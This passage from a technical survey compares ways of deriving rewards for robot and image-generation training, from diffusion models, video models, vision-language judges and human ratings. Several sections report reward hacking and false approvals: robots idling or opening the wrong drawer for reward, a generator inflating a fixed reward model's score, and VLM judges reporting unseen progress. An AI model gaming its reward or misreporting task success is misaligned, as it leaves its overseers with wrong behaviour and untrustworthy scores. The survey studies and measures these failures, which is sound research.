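| Open a door | 0% | 0% | 40% |
| Push a ball into a net | 13% | 5% | 25% |
| Open a drawer | 75% | 10% | 45% |
| Close a window | 93% | 0% | 30% |
| Average of ten tasks | 61% | 25% | 51% |

With TADPoLe's reward added to the success signal, the arm learned to open the door, which it never did with the success signal alone. On average, though, adding TADPoLe hindered learning. One plausible reason is that a frame can look like "closing a window" while the window is still open, so the robot collects reward for staying there. Adding Stable Diffusion's reward did less harm than adding CLIP's on most tasks, which is a weaker result than the headline figures suggest.

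### From frames to motion

A single frame can't show how fast a robot is moving or, often, in which direction. Video-TADPoLe therefore replaces Stable Diffusion with AnimateDiff, a text-to-video diffusion model built on it. Video-TADPoLe computes the same two terms for short overlapping windows of frames, and an action's reward is the average of the values its frame received at each position in a window. It uses a higher noise level, between 500 and 600, because at lower levels the model can recover what is hidden in one frame from less damaged parts of neighbouring frames.

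With Video-TADPoLe, the humanoid's average walking score was 146, compared with 26 for a reward based on a video version of CLIP and 275 for the true reward. A simulated dog scored only 60 out of about 280, roughly the same as with a reward program written by a language model. That program had access to the dog's speed and joint positions, whereas Video-TADPoLe had only pictures. Windows of eight or more frames produced coherent movement, but it fitted the phrase less well.

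Luo and colleagues note that the user can't control how much each word affects the reward, so a robot told to do something may stand still because the reward responds mainly to the noun. They also note that the fresh random noise at every step makes training unstable, and that the same phrase can lead to different behaviour in different runs.

### The difference between two diffusion models

TADPoLe compares one model's predictions with and without a phrase, whereas Nuti and colleagues compare a base model of ordinary behaviour with an expert model of the desired behaviour. They look for a reward function that would turn the base model into the expert when added to the base model's denoising steps. Inverse reinforcement learning also infers a reward from expert behaviour, but it often needs to retrain a policy repeatedly in a simulator.

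Let $s_1$ and $s_2$ be the diffusion scores of the base and the expert. The base denoises by following $s_1$, so to make it behave like the expert one has to add $s_2 - s_1$ at every noise level, and Nuti and colleagues prove that no other addition reproduces the expert's whole denoising process. If both scores are exact, the addition is

$$s_2 - s_1 = \nabla \log p_2 - \nabla \log p_1 = \nabla \log \frac{p_2}{p_1}$$

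The relative reward $\rho$ is the function with this gradient, so $\rho = \log(p_2/p_1)$ plus a constant. It is high for outputs the expert produces more often than the base does, however common or rare they are overall.

Suppose each sample is one number, the base produces a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and the expert's has mean 1 and the same variance. The scores are $-x$ and $1-x$. Their difference is 1 everywhere, and a function whose slope is always 1 is

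$$\rho(x) = x + C$$

To check this, multiply the base density by $e^x$:

$$e^{-x^2/2}\, e^{x} \;\propto\; e^{-(x-1)^2/2}$$

The result is the expert's density, so the expert is the KL-penalised optimum for the reward $x$ with $\beta = 1$. With $\beta = 0.5$, the optimum has mean 2, above the expert's mean of 1. A policy that maximised the reward with no penalty would increase $x$ without limit, although about 95% of the expert's samples lie between −1 and 3. The relative reward therefore makes sense only together with the base model it came from.

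The reward also depends on the noise level. If the noisy sample is $\alpha x + \sigma\epsilon$ with $\alpha^2 + \sigma^2 = 1$, the two means become 0 and $\alpha$, so the slope of the reward is $\alpha$. When the sample is nearly pure noise, the reward is almost flat because base and expert samples look alike.

### When no exact reward exists

In more than one dimension, a field of arrows, one at each point, may not be the gradient of any reward function. It is a gradient only if the total climb between two points is the same along every path, a property mathematicians call conservative. The field $(-y, x)$ isn't conservative, so no reward function has it as its gradient. Following it once around the unit circle adds up to a climb of $2\pi$, even though the path ends where it began.

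Exact scores are gradients by definition, so their difference is conservative. Trained networks only approximate scores, and nothing in ordinary diffusion training forces their outputs to be conservative. Nuti and colleagues therefore look for the reward whose gradient comes closest, by training a network $\rho_\theta$ to minimise

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{t,\,x_t}\Big[\big\lVert \nabla_{x}\rho_\theta(x_t, t) - \big(s_2(x_t,t) - s_1(x_t,t)\big)\big\rVert^2\Big]$$

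Each training step adds noise to a sample, runs both diffusion models on it, and adjusts $\rho_\theta$ so that its gradient matches the difference between their outputs. The diffusion models stay fixed. For trajectories, $\rho_\theta$ can be an average of scores for single state-action pairs, so the trained network also gives a reward for each step of the trajectory.

The first tests of the method used simulated mazes, in which a ball has to reach a goal. The base models learned from journeys between random points, and each of the 32 expert models learned from journeys to one fixed goal. In 78% of cases, the extracted reward peaked within one grid cell of that goal. New agents trained on the extracted rewards earned about 74% as much true reward as agents trained on the true reward. When the training data was cut from 10 million steps to 10,000, the peak was still within one cell of the goal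 in 75% of cases.

The second test used three simulated bodies that have to run forwards as fast as possible. Adding the extracted reward's gradient during denoising raised a weak base model's mean score from 27.75 to 32.36. Most of the gain came from one body, a two-legged walker, whose score rose from 28 to 38. A discriminator, a network trained to tell base trajectories from expert ones, raised the mean only to 27.84. In theory a perfect discriminator contains the same log ratio, so the extracted reward's advantage probably comes from matching gradients directly. The extracted reward also raised the score of a better base model, which was not used to train the reward, from 71.4 to 78.8.

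### What the Safe Stable Diffusion result measures

For images, the base was Stable Diffusion and the expert was Safe Stable Diffusion, a version designed to produce less content that is violent, hateful or otherwise inappropriate. Nuti and colleagues gave both models about 4,700 prompts written to draw out such content, and trained a reward network on the difference between the two models. The images with the highest reward in a batch were harmless, and those with the lowest were typically disturbing.

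The reward could tell the two models' images apart with over 90% accuracy. The labels recorded only which model had made each image, so this figure does not measure how well the reward detects harm. Stable Diffusion can produce a harmless image from one of these prompts, and that image is still labelled "base". A reward that responded to some harmless effect of the modified sampler, such as a change in colour, could also score well. To measure harm detection, people would have to label the images for harm.

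Stable Diffusion and Safe Stable Diffusion have identical weights. Safe Stable Diffusion differs only in its sampling procedure, which steers images away from a set of undesirable prompts as well as towards the user's prompt. The models' outputs differ essentially because of that extra steering, so the reward network recovered a judgement that the designers had already written down, rather than discovering a preference for harmless pictures in Stable Diffusion. The network could still be useful because it is small and can score images from any source. The method might also help auditors find out how two models differ when nobody has documented the difference.

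### Video models trained on expert footage

A video model can also supply a reward by estimating how probable each new frame is. Escontrela, Adeniji and colleagues (2023), in *Video Prediction Models as Rewards for Reinforcement Learning*, train a model on videos of experts and then reward an agent for making its own video probable:

$$r_t = \ln p(x_{t+1} \mid x_{1:t}) + \beta\, r_t^{\text{expl}}$$

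The last term in VIPER's reward is a bonus for exploring. VIPER needs no record of the expert's actions. It reached or approached expert level on 28 simulated tasks and Atari games without any task reward. It also learned a task with one robot arm from training videos that showed only other arms doing that task.

Besides speeding up learning, the exploration bonus helps keep the agent's behaviour as varied as the expert's. Suppose an expert flips a coin 1,000 times, and it lands heads 60% of the time. The most probable single sequence is 1,000 heads, which is about $10^{70}$ times as probable as any particular sequence with 600 heads, yet it practically never occurs. An agent that always plays heads receives a reward of $\ln 0.6 = -0.51$ per flip, while a faithful copy of the expert averages only −0.67. Adding the entropy of the agent's own behaviour, which is 0.67 per flip for the copy and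 0 for the agent that always plays heads, makes the copy score highest. Escontrela and colleagues use the exploration bonus to approximate this entropy, and their agents' behaviour collapsed without the bonus.

Other failures were similar. Robot arms in the videos moved little between frames, so the model gave standing still a high probability and the trained arms hardly moved. They moved more once the researchers used only every fourth frame. In Pong, the expert never conceded a point, so its videos never showed a score for the opponent. When the opponent did score, the agent became erratic. Hiding the scoreboard made the learned behaviour more stable.

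*Diffusion Reward* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) bases the reward on how much a model's predictions vary, rather than on the probability of the next frame. A video diffusion model, also trained on expert footage, generates possible continuations from the last two frames, and the reward is high when they vary little. The continuations should vary less after expert-like behaviour than after a fumble. This reward generalised better than VIPER's to expert videos of unfamiliar tasks, and success improved by 38% and 35% over the best competing methods on two sets of simulated tasks. As with TADPoLe on Meta-World, the agents also received a success signal, which Huang and colleagues consider crucial on complex tasks.

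### Likely and wanted

With expert footage, someone has already chosen videos of good behaviour, so "likely" is at least a rough stand-in for "wanted". Internet data has not been selected for the task in this way. The owner in the earlier example wants a robot to carry a full cup round a laptop, not over it, but suppose that most people in ordinary videos take the direct route. The percentages here are invented.

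| | Over the laptop | Round the laptop |
|---|---|---|
| Share of internet videos | 70% | 30% |
| Share of the owner's own videos | 5% | 95% |
| Log probability under internet data | −0.36 | −1.20 |
| Relative reward, owner against internet | −2.64 | 1.15 |

A reward based on probability in internet data is higher for the route the owner dislikes. The relative reward measures what the owner does more often than other people, so it is higher for the other route. But this measurement relies on the owner's videos, so a person still had to supply the judgement.

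Adding a description doesn't solve the problem. By Bayes' rule, $\log p(o \mid y) - \log p(o)$ equals $\log p(y \mid o)$ minus a constant, so the idealised version of TADPoLe's reconstruction term measures how well the phrase describes the frame. "A robot carrying a cup to a shelf" describes both routes equally well. The term may also be a poor measure of naturalness, which Luo and colleagues intend it to capture, because if an awkward pose is improbable both with the phrase and without it, the subtraction cancels most of the penalty.

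A reward based on how probable something is in internet data is much more useful for ruling out things that almost nobody films or wants, such as a knee that bends backwards, than for choosing between plausible behaviours when people disagree about which is best. It can even give excellent work a low score, because superb photographs and unusually skilful movements are rare.

### Generators as judges in 2025 and 2026

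Later work mostly gives the generator some information about the task. Luo, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Solving New Tasks by Adapting Internet Video Knowledge*, used Video-TADPoLe's reward on nine Meta-World tasks. Success averaged 39.8% with the original AnimateDiff and 68.3% when they combined its noise predictions with those of a much smaller model, trained on 25 expert videos for each of seven tasks. Seven of the nine test tasks did not appear in those videos. Each figure averages only three training runs per task, and the runs often differed widely.

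Finetuning AnimateDiff itself on the same videos lowered success to 31.0%. Yet on unfamiliar tasks, this finetuned model generated the most realistic videos of any version, by a standard measure of similarity to real simulator videos. Training the model to reproduce the simulator's appearance evidently wasn't enough to make it reliable at judging whether the robot was doing what the phrase described.

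In *Goal-Driven Reward by Video Diffusion Models for Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) instead use a video model to generate the goal, as a video of the task being completed. The reward compares the robot's recent frames with that video in the model's own embedding. A second part of the reward estimates how likely an action is to lead to the generated frame that best fits the description. On five harder Meta-World tasks, TADPoLe did worse than the other rewards they tested. When the robot had to move a puck from one bin to another, the TADPoLe policy never touched the puck. Their method raised the average return on that task from 398 to 822, but it adds to the simulator's hand-written reward rather than replacing it. The generated video also shows only one way of doing the task, which may not be the way the user prefers.

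The survey *Robotic Video World Models* (2026) lists current options for rewards, including video likelihood (used in VIPER), conditional entropy (used in Diffusion Reward) and scores from a vision-language model that rates generated frames. The same video models can also predict the results of a robot's actions, so a policy can train inside the model that supplies its reward. An error in the model could then affect both the training and the reward.

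For images and video, recent research often keeps the generator's internal features but trains a new output on human labels. Mi, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Video Generation Models Are Good Latent Reward Models*, tested this on generated videos of people, in which professional annotators had labelled the motion as satisfactory or not. A small classifier on top of a frozen video generator agreed with the labels 78.8% of the time, as often as a reward model built on a vision-language model. Finetuning the generator's layers on the labels as well raised agreement to 85.5%. The features contained information about good motion, but this is a learned reward because people had to label which motion was good.

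The practical advantage of using a diffusion model as a reward model is that it can score its own unfinished output, because it was trained on every level of noise. Most reward models need a finished picture or video. Mi and colleagues can therefore score a video while its movement is still forming, and they avoid using the memory needed to convert the generator's compressed representation, its latents, into pixels. *Generator-Aligned Reward Modeling with Target-Aware Bounded Optimization for Visual Generation* (2026) also scores latents, but it uses a small separate network to score the finished latent of an image or video for a chosen attribute.

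A reward model that shares a representation with the generator can still be hacked. In *CoRe* (2026), a video generator trained against a fixed reward model of this kind earned higher scores while its measured video quality declined. *CoRe* addresses this by updating the reward model throughout training, using real and generated videos for the same prompt at the same noise level.

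## Rewards from vision-language models asked to judge

A user can ask a vision-language model (VLM) a specific question, such as whether an image shows three cups or whether a robot went round the laptop. Embedding distances and denoising errors don't offer this kind of control. But training requires a number, and researchers get one from a VLM in three main ways.

### Three ways to get a number

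The simplest way to get a reward from a vision-language model is to ask for a score, for instance from 1 to 5, and have a program extract it from the reply. This works only if the model follows the requested format, and written numbers tend to be coarse. The robot reward model in *ProcVLM* (2026) writes its progress estimates as text, and the paper links their low resolution to the tendency of written values to fall on a few round numbers.

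The second way uses the VLM's probabilities instead of its written reply. Before a VLM writes anything, it computes a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. The reward can be the probability of "Yes" after a yes-or-no question. This reward can differ between two pictures that would both get the answer "Yes", because their probabilities might be 0.55 and 0.95.

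The third method is to show the VLM two images or clips and ask which is better. According to *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), models usually compare alternatives more reliably than they assign absolute scores. A comparison doesn't show how much better one option is, so researchers either use the result directly as a reward of +1 or −1, or fit a reward function to many comparisons.

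### From describing pictures to questioning them

*Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (Black et al., 2023), the paper that introduced DDPO, used an early reward of this kind for images. A VLM called LLaVA described each generated image, and the reward was the similarity between its description and the original prompt, measured by BERTScore recall. BERTScore recall matches each word of the prompt with the most similar word in the description and averages the similarities. The reward therefore falls when a detail from the prompt is missing, but not when there is an unwanted extra one.

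The prompts combined 45 animals with three activities, such as "a dolphin riding a bike". Stable Diffusion never drew the dolphin prompt correctly before this training, and Black and colleagues credit the improvement to what the model learned from easier prompts. Nearly all the pictures also became more like cartoons. This may be because animals doing human activities are mostly drawings in the original training data, or because LLaVA recognises simple drawings more easily. The second explanation would make the change a mild case of reward hacking, but the experiment can't distinguish between the two.

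LLaVA also had to describe the picture without seeing the user's prompt, so it could leave out a detail the prompt had specified. Later methods put the prompt into the question. *CARINOX* (2025) describes several, including TIFA, which asks about objects, attributes and relations, and DSG, which first turns the prompt into a graph of things and the relations between them. For "three red cups on a wooden table", the questions might be whether there are cups, whether there are three, whether they are red and whether the table is wooden. A picture of four red cups on a wooden table would fail only the question about number.

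VQAScore, from *Evaluating Text-to-Visual Generation with Image-to-Text Generation* (2024), is the probability that a vision-language model answers "Yes" to a single question about the whole prompt. Because the answer being scored is fixed in advance, the model doesn't have to generate text one token at a time.

*PromptEcho* (2026) returns to the request for a description but doesn't let the VLM write one. It measures how probable the original prompt would be as the reply. For an image $x$, a fixed request $q$ and a prompt with tokens $c_1, \dots, c_n$, the reward is, up to scale,

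$$R = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(c_i \mid x, q, c_1, \dots, c_{i-1})$$

If the picture has no table, the word "table" becomes less probable and the reward falls. The reward is an estimate of $\log p(y \mid o)$, which TADPoLe's reconstruction term approximates with a denoiser.

Recent systems often use checklists. *RubricRL* (2025) adapts the checklist to each prompt. *WeLM-Image* (2026) uses one that covers the number of objects, their attributes and positions, actions, and things the prompt says to leave out. It adds three VLM rewards for aesthetics, rendered text and natural appearance. All four rewards come from VLMs trained for the purpose, whereas *PromptEcho* uses a VLM without further training.

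### TOPReward: progress from the probability of "True"

A robot learns faster if it gets a reward during the task as well as at the end. Progress estimation therefore scores how much of the task is done at each moment, usually on a scale from 0 to 1. The current view may not be enough to judge progress. Zhang and colleagues point out that a robot that has to move several objects looks much the same when it picks up the first and the second.

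An earlier prompting method, Generative Value Learning (GVL), shuffles the frames of a video and asks a VLM to write a completion percentage for each. *OpenGVL* (2025) found that open models reached only about 60–70% of the best proprietary models' scores on this task. Chen, Harrison and colleagues (2026), in *TOPReward*, suspected that the open models understood the videos well enough but were bad at writing numbers. Their method avoids written numbers:

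1. Choose evenly spaced moments in the video, and for each one take the clip from the start up to that moment.
2. Give the VLM the clip and a statement that it shows a robot completing the instruction, and ask whether the statement is true.
3. Use the log probability of the answer "True" as the reward:

$$r_t = \log p(\text{True} \mid \text{video up to } t,\ \text{instruction})$$

4. To draw a progress curve, rescale the values within each video so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1.

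The last step can only be done after the attempt ends. It also makes the highest value in every failed attempt 1, so only the raw values can be compared across attempts.

Chen and colleagues also tried scoring the probability of the whole instruction, much as *PromptEcho* does with a prompt, but this worked less well. They suspect that if the instruction is to peel an apple, just having an apple in view makes the word "apple" probable.

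The benchmark has 130 real tasks on four robot platforms, including folding a towel, pouring tea and pushing puzzle pieces together to spell "GO". People marked when each stage of a task began and ended. The progress test uses 497 successful attempts at 113 of the tasks. The main measure is the rank correlation between the order of the frames and their scores.

| Method | Model | Rank correlation |
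|---|---|---|
| GVL | Molmo2-8B | 0.00 |
| GVL | Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.32 |
| TOPReward | Molmo2-8B | 0.62 |
| TOPReward | Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.94 |
| TOPReward | Qwen3-VL-32B | 0.86 |
| Robometer, a trained reward model | Robometer-4B | 0.86 |

With the same open model, basing the reward on the model's probability of "True" instead of a number it wrote raised the correlation from 0.32 to 0.94. But a reward that only tracked elapsed time would score a perfect 1 on this test, because every attempt succeeded and progress mostly rose with time. Chen and colleagues therefore also paired videos with the wrong instructions, which would not change such a reward. On 150 successful attempts, the average reward fell from −1.68 with the right instructions to −5.04 with the wrong ones, so "True" was typically about 29 times less probable.

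To detect success, they combined the rise in the model's confidence over the attempt with its answer to a separate yes-or-no question about the whole video. With Qwen3-VL-32B, the combined score separated 150 successes from 129 failures with an AUC of 0.965, compared with 0.930 for Robometer. In imitation training, they gave more weight to steps where the reward rose. Across six real tasks with ten trials each, the average share of subtasks completed increased from 48% to 68%.

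TOPReward is sensitive to seemingly trivial details of the prompt. Wrapping the same question in the standard chat format reduced Qwen3-VL-8B's average correlation on three robot platforms from 0.945 to 0.500. Gemini 2.5 Pro's interface requires a chat format, which may be why TOPReward did worse than GVL with that model on another collection of robot data (0.43 against 0.57). *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) shows that paraphrasing the instruction can also lead VLMs to give contradictory rewards to the same attempt.

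### RoboReward: making failures out of successes

The alternative is to finetune a VLM to give scores. But large robot datasets consist mainly of successful demonstrations, and a model that has seen only successes can't learn what a failure looks like. In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) created examples of failure from the successful demonstrations in two ways.

The first way keeps the video and changes the instruction. If a robot puts a pepper in a pot on the stove, the same video is a partial success for "place pepper in the shelf" and a complete failure for "clean the pot on the stove". GPT-5 mini described each video and planned the ways of failing, a smaller language model wrote the new instructions, and GPT-5 mini checked them. The second way keeps the instruction and cuts the video short. Lee and colleagues also added attempts from RoboArena, a collection of real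 tests in which people had scored both successes and failures. Every example has a score from 1 (no relevant change) to 5 (a perfect result).

They finetuned two sizes of Qwen3-VL, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, on about 45,000 examples. The benchmark has another 2,831 with different task descriptions, and a person confirmed each label. It measures the average distance between a model's score and the correct one, so lower is better. These are 8 of the 22 models tested:

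| Rank | Model | Error, whole benchmark | Error, RoboArena part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | RoboReward 8B | 0.665 | 0.768 |
| 2 | GPT-5 mini | 0.691 | 0.862 |
| 3 | GPT-5 | 0.811 | 1.028 |
| 4 | RoboReward 4B | 0.845 | 0.806 |
| 5 | Gemini 3 Pro (preview) | 0.851 | 1.234 |
| 7 | Qwen3-VL 8B, not finetuned | 0.892 | 0.847 |
| 11 | Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 0.906 | 1.002 |
| 16 | Qwen3-VL 4B, not finetuned | 1.032 | 0.929 |

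GPT-5 mini's second place may overstate its ability, because it helped make and check many of the labels, and the people who confirmed them could see its reasoning. On the RoboArena part, where people gave the scores, it did slightly worse than the much smaller Qwen3-VL 8B. The general-purpose models all date from 2025, so the ranking does not cover the newest ones.

Without the artificial failures, the 4B model's error on the whole benchmark rose from 0.845 to 1.450. When only the shortened videos were removed, it rose to 1.075. Its error on RoboArena hardly changed in either case, so real failures on one type of robot evidently didn't prepare the model for other types.

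Lee and colleagues also tested whether accuracy on a benchmark matters for training. They took reward models of varying accuracy, used each to train policies on three simulated tasks, and found a correlation of 0.83 between the accuracy of the reward and the policy's final success. A learned progress score also worked much better than a learned success-or-failure label. They then trained a real robot arm on two tasks, with a reward at the end of each attempt, and ran 20 trials per result:

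| Source of the reward | Move a toy monkey onto a towel | Open a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (the original policy) | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| A person | 75% | 90% |

A difference of 0.24 points in average error thus accompanied a large difference in what the robot learned. Two tasks and two reward models are too few to show how general that relationship is, but the result is consistent with the simulations.

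### Large Reward Models: labels from the clock

Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Large Reward Models*, finetuned three models from Qwen3-VL-8B, one for each kind of answer. The first compares two frames and outputs +1 if the later one is closer to the goal and −1 if it is further away. The second outputs a progress score from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, and the third classifies the task as complete or incomplete.

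They based their training labels on elapsed time, taking eleven evenly spaced frames from each demonstration and labelling them 0.0, 0.1 and so on up to 1.0. This needs no hand labelling and works for any successful recording, including videos of people. However, if a robot spends the first half of a video searching for a cup, the middle frame is labelled 0.5 even though the robot hasn't touched anything yet. Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery*, criticise such labels for confusing elapsed time with progress. They released 3,156 recordings with stages and real mistakes marked, and their own labels fall during a mistake and rise again during the recovery.

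Wu and colleagues compared rewards by using them to finetune the same policy on simulated tasks:

| Reward | Success after training |
|---|---|
| None (the original policy) | 55.6% |
| TOPReward | 51.1% |
| RoboReward 8B | 53.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, written progress score | 54.4% |
| Robometer-4B | 57.4% |
| Large Reward Models, progress score | 58.9% |
| The simulator's own reward | 60.7% |

Training on TOPReward or RoboReward left the policy worse than before. But each figure comes from a single training run, and even training on the simulator's own reward gained only 5 points, so small differences in this table mean little. Finetuning also made almost no difference to accuracy in judging whether the task was complete, which was 69.4% with it and 69.2% without it.

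The difference was clearer on real robots. Wu and colleagues scored 60 attempts per task and retrained the policy mainly on those with high scores. When their finetuned model did the scoring, success rose on all four tasks. When the original Qwen3-VL did it, success at pulling a tissue from its box rose from 8% to 95%, but success at opening a drawer fell from 47% to 18%.

These rewards combine extraction and learning in different proportions. TOPReward is extracted, but some labelled outcomes influenced its design, because Chen and colleagues chose the word "True" after finding that its probability differed most between successful and failed attempts. RoboReward gets its ability to recognise a drawer and understand an instruction from Qwen3-VL, whose image encoder Lee and colleagues left unchanged. Its scale from 1 to 5 is learned, but only about a sixth of the training examples have scores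 that a person gave to a robot's attempt. The scale in Large Reward Models is also learned, but nobody judged progress, and people contributed by completing the tasks they demonstrated. Any of these rewards is used as an extracted reward when it is applied to a new task without further training.

### Can open models judge progress without finetuning?

Chen and colleagues conclude that VLMs can estimate progress if one reads the right output. *PROGRESSLM* (2026) tested 14 VLMs and reached nearly the opposite conclusion, that robust estimates appear only after training for the task. The models had to estimate progress from a single observation, and many gave degenerate answers, changed their estimates with the camera angle, or handled unanswerable questions badly. *Robo2Process* (2026) tested progress within a single movement. The best model without finetuning was right 34.4% of the time, compared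 with 33.3% for guessing.

These results are compatible because the tests differ in the model's inputs and required outputs. TOPReward gives the model everything that has happened so far and requires only that its confidence rise over a successful attempt. A model could do that well and still be unable to tell from one frame whether a gripper is holding a handle.

*D&A* (2026) offers evidence on how well VLMs judge failed attempts, a harder task, without finetuning. It attributes many errors to confirmation bias, in which the VLM is biased towards success and reports progress that never happened. To counter this, the VLM is prompted to describe the video and define complete success before scoring the attempt against an explicit rubric. This prompting alone matched or surpassed finetuned reward models.

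Having a model describe a video before scoring it can help only if the description is right. Lee and colleagues found that Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 gave 5 out of 5 to an attempt in which the drawer stayed shut. When they asked it to describe the video, it described the gripper closing around the handle and pulling.

On balance, open VLMs contain usable information about progress without finetuning, and asking them for a written number hides much of it. It is less certain whether that information is reliable enough to train a policy. TOPReward had a correlation of 0.94 but still did poorly in Wu and colleagues' comparison, where the finetuned RoboReward also failed to help.

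### When most rewarded attempts are failures

A shut drawer with a perfect score is a false positive, and false positives do the most harm when success is rare. Suppose a reward model approves 90% of successful attempts and wrongly approves 10% of failures. Out of 1,000 attempts:

| Attempts that succeed | Approved successes | Approved failures | Failures among approved attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
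| 1% | 9 | 99 | 92% |
| 5% | 45 | 95 | 68% |
| 10% | 90 | 90 | 50% |
| 50% | 450 | 50 | 10% |

The robot that had to move the toy monkey started with a 5% success rate. At that rate, two-thirds of the attempts the model approved would be failures. To reduce that share to 10%, the model could approve only about 1 in 190 failed attempts.

Suppose each new policy imitates the approved attempts of the last one. The success rate then depends on which failures the model approves. If the errors are random, every round multiplies the odds of success by nine, and the success rate rises from 5% to 32%, 81% and then 97%. If the model instead always approves the same kind of failure, such as holding the monkey above the towel without letting go, and this accounts for 10% of failures at the start, the first round again gives 32%. But all the remaining failures are then of that kind, and the model approves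 every one while still rejecting a tenth of the successes, so the success rate falls to 30% and then 28%.

Systematic errors of this kind occur in practice. Lee and colleagues found that Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 gave a perfect score when a monkey was hovering over the towel. *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured how such errors affect training, using a simulated robot that had to open the middle drawer of several. The original policy succeeded in 17.2% of attempts and opened the wrong drawer in 14.1%.

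| Reward used for training | Change in success | Change in wrong-drawer failures |
|---|---|---|
| RoboReward 8B | +5.9 points | +11.6 points |
| Robometer | +10.2 points | +10.9 points |
| The simulator's own reward | +13.9 points | +1.6 points |

Robometer separated successes from wrong-drawer failures with an AUC of 0.54, barely above chance. The usual accuracy check would have hidden this weakness, because Robometer's AUC for separating successes from failures in general was 0.85. Most failures were attempts in which little happened, and those are easy to recognise. The success rate alone would also have suggested that both reward models worked.

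Luo and colleagues explain the result with the KL-penalised optimum. Training makes an outcome more common if it scores higher than the outcomes it can replace. Opening the wrong drawer scored far higher than doing almost nothing, so training made both wrong-drawer failures and successes more common, at the expense of those low-scoring failures. On a physical robot, wrong-drawer failures rose from 8.3% with the original policy to 24.2% after training with Robometer.

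The same explanation provides a test that needs no training. One runs the original policy, sorts its failures by kind, and checks whether any kind scores well above the average. The test's prediction was right in all nine of Luo and colleagues' studies. They also found a fix: before scoring each frame, redraw it with the objects that the instruction doesn't mention back in their starting positions. A robot that opens the wrong drawer then appears to have moved nothing. With this change, training with Robometer raised success by 14.1 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.9.

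## Learning a reward from human ratings of images

The most direct way to find out which pictures people like is to ask them. Researchers choose prompts, generate several images for each, and collect ratings or comparisons. They then train a network to predict these judgements and test it on judgements not used in training. The resulting reward model can score millions of new images. The meaning of its scores depends on the prompts, the images and the question the raters answered.

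### The LAION aesthetics predictor

The predictor that supplied the reward in the RAFT experiment is about as simple as a reward model can be. Schuhmann (2022), in *LAION-Aesthetics*, describes how LAION, a nonprofit that releases open datasets, built it. The predictor takes the CLIP embedding $\phi(x)$ of an image and computes a weighted sum of its entries:

$$r(x) = w \cdot \phi(x) + b$$

The team fitted $w$ and $b$ to people's ratings, from 1 to 10, of how much they liked a picture. The data included 176,000 ratings of AI-generated images, 250,000 rated photographs from a photography website, and 15,000 rated logos. Some deeper networks predicted the ratings slightly better, but the team kept the linear model because they thought its ranking of web images looked best.

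Stable Diffusion's creators trained its first version on the 600 million captioned images that scored 5 or higher, so this predictor shaped the base model before anyone finetuned it. *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (Taylor, Agnew and colleagues, 2026) describes the predictor as still widely used for filtering training data and grading generated images, although it favours some subjects and styles over others. It also doesn't take the prompt as input, so a handsome picture of a dog gets the same score whether the user asked for a dog or a cat.

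### A reward for following the prompt

In *Aligning Text-to-Image Models using Human Feedback* (early 2023), Lee, Liu and colleagues collected human labels and used them to finetune an image model. They combined 25 objects with numbers, colours and backgrounds to get about 2,700 prompts, such as "two green dogs in a city", and generated up to 60 images per prompt with Stable Diffusion 1.5. Labellers marked each of 27,528 images as good or bad based only on whether it matched the prompt. They marked 70% of the images for colour prompts as good, but 34% of those for counting prompts.

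The reward model is a small network on top of CLIP's embeddings of the image $x$ and the prompt $c$. Training minimises the squared error $(y - r(x,c))^2$, where the label $y$ is 1 for a good image and 0 for a bad one. Because the labels are 0 and 1, the output that minimises this error is the probability that a labeller approves the image.

An auxiliary task makes the reward model pay closer attention to the text. For every approved image, a program writes altered prompts, for example "blue dog" and "green dog" when the original was "red dog". The reward model then has to pick out the original, $c_i$, from the full list, with probability

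$$P(i \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,c_i)/T}}{\sum_j e^{r(x,c_j)/T}}$$

where $T$ is a constant that sets how sharply the choice depends on the rewards. This task needs no further labels, and it made the reward more accurate on both familiar and new prompts. On prompts with objects missing from the training set, the finished model agreed with people about which of two images was better roughly 80% of the time. CLIP similarity did worse.

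Finetuning then minimised

$$-\mathbb{E}_{\text{generated}}\big[r(x,c)\log p_\theta(x \mid c)\big] - \eta\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{pretraining}}\big[\log p_\theta(x \mid c)\big]$$

The first term is ordinary training on the model's own images, with each image weighted by its reward. Its optimum is the distribution proportional to $p(x \mid c)\,r(x,c)$, the same distribution a reviewer would produce by keeping each image with probability $r$. Reward-weighted finetuning is therefore curated finetuning with a network in place of the reviewer, so Lee and colleagues could include 16,000 unlabelled images. The second term, with weight $\eta$, continues training on 625,000 web images that the LAION predictor had scored at 6.5 or higher.

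Nine raters per prompt compared the finetuned model with the original on 120 prompts, half of them with new objects. On half the prompts, at least seven of the nine preferred the finetuned model for matching the text. Image quality got slightly worse, and some images were oversaturated or repeated the same object. The ordinary pictures and the unlabelled images both helped to limit the damage:

| Finetuning data | Average learned reward | FID |
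|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.43 | 14.0 |
| Labelled images only | 0.69 | 26.6 |
| Labelled and unlabelled images | 0.79 | 21.0 |
| Both, and ordinary pictures | 0.79 | 16.8 |

FID measures how far a set of generated images is from a set of real ones, so lower is better. The last two rows have the same reward but quite different image quality. The reward could not reflect this difference because labellers had judged images only on their match to the prompt.

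The reward model was also useful for selecting images without any finetuning. Lee and colleagues generated 16 images for each prompt with the original model and kept the four with the highest reward. A clear majority of raters preferred the finetuned model's images for matching the prompt on 20% of prompts, and the selected images on 10%. For image quality, a clear majority preferred the finetuned model's images on 3% of prompts and the selected images on 20%. However, selection takes more computation for every request and leaves the model unchanged.

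### Reward models trained on comparisons

Good-or-bad labels suit prompts with a checkable answer. Lee and colleagues expected rankings to be more informative for artistic or open-ended prompts, and the next reward models all used comparisons. Most of them fit the Bradley-Terry model or a close variant, so they differ mainly in which people made the comparisons and which images they compared.

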